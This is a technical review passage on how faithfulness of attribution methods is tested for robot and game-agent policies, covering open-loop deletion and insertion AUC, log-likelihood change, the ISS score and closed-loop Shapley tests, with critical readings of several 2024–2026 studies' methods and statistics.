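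Many robots also execute only the first few steps of a chunk before predicting a new one. A tester can compute the action difference over just those steps, but the change-of-variables formula gives the likelihood of the whole chunk, not of the executed steps alone.

### Running an open-loop test

An open-loop test scores single predictions on recorded inputs, without letting the robot continue from altered versions of those inputs. With the choices above, the test runs as follows.

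1. **Fix the reference actions.** Run the policy on the full input, store several of the actions it samples, and use the same ones for every deletion and every attribution method.
2. **Fix the noise.** Draw a set of noise values once and reuse it for the full input and for all altered versions. For a diffusion or flow-matching loss, reuse the denoising steps or times as well.
3. **Choose the score.** For a tokenised policy, use the exact log-likelihood and also record how far the command moves. For a flow-matching policy with a small chunk, the change-of-variables likelihood may be affordable. Otherwise, use the loss with the weights of the lower bound, or the squared action difference with each dimension divided by its standard deviation in the training data.
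4. **Average over the draws.** Do this at each point of the curve before any normalisation, because a draw whose action never changes would otherwise lead to a division of zero by zero.
5. **Normalise for each input.** For a log-likelihood, apply min-max normalisation. For an action difference dₖ after k of n deletions, use 1 − dₖ/dₙ, which also runs from 1 to 0. Set a minimum range in advance and count the inputs that fall below it.
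6. **Report the raw range beside the AUC.** State how far emptying the whole input moves the action, in centimetres and degrees, along with any drop in nats and the AUC of a random order.

For example, one method on one policy might have a deletion AUC of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for deletion in random order. Removing the whole image might move the robot's hand by 6 cm and lower the log-likelihood by 9 nats.

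## What have faithfulness tests on robot policies found?

Few studies have tested explanations of robot policies. Some compute insertion and deletion AUC, while others measure how much the policy's output changes. The clearest result so far is that the inputs with the largest immediate effect on a robot's action are often, but not always, the ones it needs to finish its task.

### Game-playing agents

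Early tests used video-game agents, which choose from a short list of actions and so give each action a probability, as a classifier does for classes. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) computed insertion and deletion AUC for agents in four 2D games, a 3D shooter and a driving simulator. The tests tracked the probability of the action the agent chose on the full image.

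The attribution method VisionMask is a network that draws a heat map for each available action. It is trained to mark pixels so that the agent keeps its action when it receives only those pixels and has no preference among actions when it receives only the others. The table compares VisionMask with RISE in three of the six environments, with areas under the curve in percent.

| Environment | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, RISE |
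|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 | 18.9 | 67.6 | 38.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 | 26.2 | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| Driving simulator | 19.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 22.1 |

VisionMask had the best insertion score of six methods in every environment and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros. Its training objective closely resembles the two tests, which makes these results weaker evidence of faithfulness. The scores also depended on the replacement value. In Super Mario Bros., using black instead of the game's background colour improved VisionMask's deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8 but worsened its insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7.

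In the driving simulator, all six methods had deletion scores between 19.8 and 20.9, probably because of the scale of the agent's outputs. Zuo and colleagues trained the agents for this environment and the 3D shooter with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. VisionMask converts an agent's outputs to probabilities with a softmax. Doubling every reward in the game would double the estimates, which would sharpen the probabilities and change the areas under the curves, even though the agent would still prefer the same actions.

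### Blurring random patches

For a robot arm with continuous actions, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, proposed the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). It is an attribution method that uses the size of the change in the action. It blurs a random set of image patches, runs the policy and measures the squared difference between the new action and the original one. After N random masks, the score of patch i is

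ISSᵢ = (1 / N(1 − p)) × Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖aₖ − a‖²

Here a is the policy's action on the full image, aₖ is its action under mask k, and mᵢₖ is 1 if the mask leaves patch i visible and 0 if it blurs it. The probability that a patch stays visible is p. The score is the average change in the action over the masks that blur the patch. RISE instead uses the masks that leave a pixel visible.

The divisor N(1 − p) is the expected number of masks that blur a patch. Using it instead of the actual number adds noise. Suppose 100 masks each blur 70% of the patches and all change the action by the same amount. Every patch should get the same score, but a patch blurred 75 times scores 15% more than one blurred 65 times. Zhang and colleagues chose the fixed divisor because it makes the estimate unbiased and avoids dividing by very small counts. With 100 masks, such counts almost never occur, and dividing by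 the actual number would remove this noise.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks with p = 0.3. They define p as the probability of keeping a patch in their algorithm but call it the masking ratio in their results, so it is unclear whether the masks blurred 70% or 30% of the image. Computing one heat map took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single prediction.

### When action error can stand in for causal influence

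In theory, ISS measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after the alteration. If the policy is Gaussian with fixed variance, this divergence is proportional to the squared action difference. Zhang and colleagues describe that assumption as standard for policies trained by regression.

The policy tested, π0.5, uses flow matching and can represent distributions of any shape. The paper argues that it follows one dominant course of action in each situation, citing plots of the robot's hand paths in four tasks. It acknowledges that the squared difference can fail when a policy has several modes, as with the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Even with one mode, the proportionality breaks if the distribution's width varies between inputs. The printed algorithm does not specify whether the original and altered runs use the same sampling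 noise. If they don't, part of every score is random variation between samples.

### Irrelevant regions and task success

Zhang and colleagues used ISS to test whether a policy relies on the wrong parts of an image. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks from the AGNOSTOS benchmark and tested it on these and 23 unseen ones. The simulator labelled every image region as part of the robot, relevant to the task, or a nuisance, such as the background or a distracting object. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of ISS's highest-scoring regions that are nuisances.

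The policy succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the tasks it had trained on and 24.0% on unseen tasks. Across all 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, the correlation between the Nuisance Mass Ratio and the success rate was −0.77 when the ratio was calculated from the top 10% of the heat map. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs, and this one gave the strongest correlation.

The lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability*, published by the International Conference on Machine Learning, says that robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But the correlation behind this claim combines trained and unseen tasks. If unseen tasks have both higher nuisance ratios (the share of the heat map that falls on irrelevant details) and lower success, the combined correlation will be negative even if the ratio doesn't predict success among the unseen tasks.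 The amount of background also differs between tasks. If irrelevant details fill 80% of an image, a random heat map has a ratio of about 0.8, so a fairer comparison would first subtract their share of the image from the ratio.

The correlation also doesn't show that relying on the background causes failure. A policy that can't recognise an unfamiliar object may respond to the background because nothing else in the image is informative to it.

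### Comparing ISS with attention maps

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with attention weights and with the norm of each patch's internal vector. They altered the nuisance regions of 1,000 recorded episodes with textures, geometric changes and patches. For each kind of alteration, they correlated the change in the heat map with the change in the policy's action.

| Attribution method | Correlations for the three alterations |
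|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention weights | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Vector norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

ISS was most closely related to the action in all three cases. The comparison didn't involve removing the top-ranked patches to see whether they mattered, so it isn't a deletion test. It also favours ISS, which is computed from changes in the action. A heat map could change whenever the action changes and still mark the wrong object.

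Another test measured whether each heat map stayed the same when noise was added to the nuisance regions. The 200 episodes were chosen because noise barely changed the policy's action in them. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for the vector norm. Stability is desirable here because the policy's behaviour hardly changed, but a method that drew the same map for every image would also score 1, the maximum.

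### Log-likelihood change in navigation

Vision-language navigation policies follow written directions through a building using camera images. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, tested explanations of these policies with a log-likelihood change, which they call Action-Space Delta-NLL. It tracks the action that the policy selected on the full input, and a corrected version subtracts the average change caused by random masks:

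corrected ΔNLL = ΔNLL for the highlighted regions − average ΔNLL for random masks

The correction builds the random-deletion check from the section on unfamiliar inputs into the score, but the formula doesn't specify the size or shape of the random masks. If they are smaller than the highlighted regions, the correction will be too weak, and a method that highlights more of the image will look better.

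Yao and colleagues applied the measure to simulated navigation on two sets of instructions, R2R and RxR. Their own attribution method combines attention weights with gradients and gives more weight to past images that relate to the current part of the instructions. The next table shows the corrected scores for NaVILA, a policy for legged robots.

| Attribution method | R2R (nats) | RxR (nats) |
|---|---|---|
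| Yao and colleagues' method | 0.320 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.177 | 0.278 |
| TAM | 0.149 | 0.233 |
| DEX-AR | 0.145 | 0.211 |

On R2R, a score of 0.320 means that the chosen action was about 27% less likely after masking the highlighted regions than after random masking. For Grad-CAM, the figure is 16%. On RxR, the lead over Grad-CAM is only 0.006 nats, and the paper gives no error bars, so the difference may be due to chance.

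The parts of the method designed for navigation, a weighting of past images and a filter that removes isolated spots, account for less than half of its lead on R2R. Without them, the method scored 0.266, well above Grad-CAM. Adding only the weighting raised the score to 0.278, and adding only the filter raised it to 0.308.

Subtracting the score for random masks does not correct for differences in output scale. The method's lead over DEX-AR fell from 0.174 nats on R2R to 0.073 on RxR for the NaVILA policy, but rose from 0.052 to 0.187 for StereoNav. These changes could reflect the quality of the explanations or the sharpness of each policy's action probabilities on the two datasets. The sign of the lead is more informative than its size, and it was positive for all three policies on both datasets.

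Yao and colleagues also combine the corrected score with a precision score in a harmonic mean, which they call an F1 score. Precision measures how well the highlighted regions match objects related to the instructions, so it tests plausibility. The F1 score also depends on an arbitrary choice of logarithm base. Their method's F1 score on R2R is 0.37 with natural logarithms, but would be 0.45 with base 2 for the same policy and heat map.

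### Rerunning the robot to the end of the task

The tests described so far score single predictions. *IMPACT-VLA* (September 2026) instead uses closed-loop tests, in which the robot acts on altered inputs and its actions affect what its cameras record next. It tests the policy OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated LIBERO tasks. The policy receives images from two cameras, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction.

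The method records one successful attempt at each task and divides it into phases where the robot's movement changes. The policy plans eight steps at a time, so the method moves each boundary to the nearest point where the policy receives new input. It then pairs each phase with each of the four inputs to form blocks, such as the wrist camera during the second phase. A typical task has five phases and therefore 20 blocks.

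The method first replaces every input with a mean image, a mean position or an empty instruction. It then restores the blocks one at a time in random order and reruns the whole task after each. A block's score is its average effect on task success over 128 random orders, which approximates its Shapley value. With 20 blocks, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs of one task.

One faithfulness test removes the top one to five blocks and measures the loss of task success, and the other keeps only those blocks and measures the success that remains. A higher partial AUC is better in both.

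| Attribution method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| *IMPACT-VLA* | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leaving out one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full method beats ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action, and the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. This suggests that the inputs that change the next action most are not always the ones the task depends on. Ranking by immediate action change still achieves about 74% of the full method's improvement over random order on deletion, and computing its scores doesn't require rerunning the task.

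The comparison favours the full method because that method ranks blocks by their effect on task success, and the test measures the same effect with the same replacement values. It is also unclear whether the full method does better on deletion than leaving out one block at a time, which needs only one altered condition per block. The full method's thousands of extra runs therefore bring little benefit on this test.

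Deletion scores may be close together because task success can't fall below zero. If deleting the first block makes the robot fail every time, the score is already at its maximum, and the order of the next four blocks can't change it.

Insertion has the opposite problem because, with 20 blocks, keeping the top five still replaces the other 15, and the robot almost always fails. Replacing just the most important of the four inputs lowered task success by 0.948 on average, so few robots would probably succeed with most of their inputs missing. If a task requires the wrist camera in all five phases and the instruction in the first, the robot needs six blocks, so even a perfect ranking scores zero when only five are kept. *IMPACT-VLA* therefore uses insertion only to compare rankings under limited information. The score of 0.104 doesn't mean that the explanation captures a tenth of what the policy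 relied on.

The choice of replacement value mattered less than in some image tests. When the method used grey, blurred or noisy images instead of mean images, the rank correlations between block scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. In simulated games simple enough to calculate every Shapley value exactly, estimates from 128 random orders had a rank correlation above 0.89 with the true scores. This supports the accuracy of the estimates, but doesn't show that Shapley values correctly describe what a policy relies on.

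### When an earlier loss makes later inputs matter

A robot that loses an input early may compensate with another one later. *IMPACT-VLA* tests this by removing pairs of blocks from different phases. For pairs with a negative interaction, restoring the later block raised task success by an average of 0.025 when the earlier block was present and 0.082 when it was missing.

The selection of the pairs guaranteed this increase, because a negative interaction means, by definition, that the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing. Better evidence comes from a retest of 38 of the strongest negative pairs on new combinations of the other blocks. Their average interaction was −0.066, with a confidence interval from −0.106 to −0.029. The effect persisted, but it was weaker than for the strongest positive pairs, which averaged 0.182.

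The robot can also finish the task without returning to its original path. The later block helped rescue the task in 81.3% of the negative pairs where removing the earlier block had pushed the hand off course. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without bringing the hand back towards the path of the successful attempt. A test that measures distance from that path would miss these recoveries.

### Sensitivity and success in four navigation policies

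In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same policies. They adapted ISS to four navigation policies by measuring how much an alteration changed the planned position and heading. In the open-loop test, they blurred a share of the past images in a policy's memory, from oldest to newest, at recorded points along the correct route. In the closed-loop test, they blurred past images while the policy navigated by itself.

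| Policy | Success, nothing blurred | Success, 50% blurred | Success, 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

CorrectNav's planned movements were quite sensitive to blurred memory, but it retained the most success. AwareVLN was less sensitive in the open-loop test, but its success rate fell by 42.5 percentage points, the largest drop among the four policies. Makowski and colleagues conclude that sensitivity has no apparent correlation with success, and that robustness depends mainly on a policy's ability to recover using its other inputs.

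This conclusion rests on only four policies. Even if sensitivity were unrelated to success, ranking the policies by each would give the same order by chance one time in 24, so a sample this small can hardly confirm or rule out a correlation. The policies also plan different numbers of steps, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Makowski and colleagues normalise each policy's scores separately, which shows when a policy is most sensitive but removes information about which policy is more sensitive overall.

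The success rates are also noisy. They are consistent with 134 trials per condition, which would give each rate a standard error of about 4 percentage points. DualVLN's success rate rose from 42.5% to 50.8% when the blurred share increased from 30% to 40%, more likely by chance than because blurring helped. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the large losses at 90%.

Makowski and colleagues also deleted words from the instructions. The planned movement stayed exactly the same in 48% of AwareVLN's samples and 3% of NaVILA's. They interpret AwareVLN's result as robustness to the missing words, but a policy that takes its most probable action may become much less certain without moving differently. For example, if deletion lowers the probability of turning left from 0.9 to 0.6, the robot still turns left, so the movement score is zero, but the log-likelihood drops by 0.41 nats.

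For 200 decisions, the researchers marked by hand which parts of the image should matter. Depending on the policy, 48% to 66% of the pixels that ISS ranked in the top 1% were in these regions. The researchers interpret the top-ranked pixels outside them as a sign that the policies also respond to irrelevant cues. This comparison tests whether the policies use the same evidence as people, and its result is only as reliable as ISS.

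### What each kind of test misses

An open-loop test gives every input the same starting point, so any difference in the action comes from the alteration or from sampling noise. But it can't show how that difference affects later steps. Suppose deleting part of the image shifts every action 0.5 cm to the left, and the open-loop test records that shift. If the policy never corrects the error, the hand is 20 cm off after 40 steps. If the policy corrects half of the accumulated error at every step, the hand never drifts more than 1 cm. Both cases get the same open-loop score, even though the first can make the robot fail and the second can leave its path almost unchanged.

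Errors can also grow because the robot reaches situations that its training didn't cover. In a closed-loop test, the deletion also changes later images, even those the tester doesn't alter. A large drop in success may mean that the policy relied on the deleted input, or that a small mistake put the robot in a situation it couldn't recover from. Both possibilities matter to someone deploying the robot, but only reliance on the deleted input explains the original action.

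Task success doesn't measure how well a robot performs a task. A robot that grasps a cup smoothly and one that knocks over a glass first may both count as successful. Success also gives little information per run. With 16 attempts at a task that the robot completes half the time, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so a tester needs many runs to detect a small effect. A tester who controls the sampling noise can detect the same effect by measuring the action difference on a single recorded image.

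On the other hand, task success doesn't depend on output scale, because narrowing a policy's action distribution changes the success rate only if it changes what the robot does. The policy's competence still limits the score, because if a policy completes half its tasks, its success rate can fall by at most 50 percentage points.

### The missing comparison

The studies divide as follows.

| Study | Policies | Recorded quantity | Kind of measure | Test |
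|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Game and driving agents | Probability of the chosen action | Insertion and deletion AUC | Open-loop |
| Zhang and colleagues | π0.5 | Squared action difference | Size of the change | Open-loop |
| Yao and colleagues | NaVILA, NaVid, StereoNav | Log-likelihood of the chosen action | Size of the change | Open-loop |
| Makowski and colleagues | Four navigation policies | Change in position and heading | Size of the change | Open-loop, with separate closed-loop trials |
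| *IMPACT-VLA* | OpenVLA-OFT | Task success | Partial insertion and deletion AUC | Closed-loop |

A limited literature search found no study that compares log-likelihood change with insertion and deletion AUC on the same generative robot policy, though it may have missed recent work. The results in the table can't replace such a comparison, because the policies, tasks and recorded quantities all differ. OpenVLA-OFT also has no log-likelihood to compare, because it is a regression policy.

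Comparing the two measures would take fairly little computation on a policy that outputs action tokens, since its exact log-likelihood is easy to calculate. A tester could delete patches in the order given by each of several attribution methods and record the log-likelihood after each step. These values would give both the drop in log-likelihood at a fixed cut-off and the area under the normalised curve. If different attribution methods scored best on the two measures, closed-loop runs could show which method had found the inputs that the robot needed for its task.
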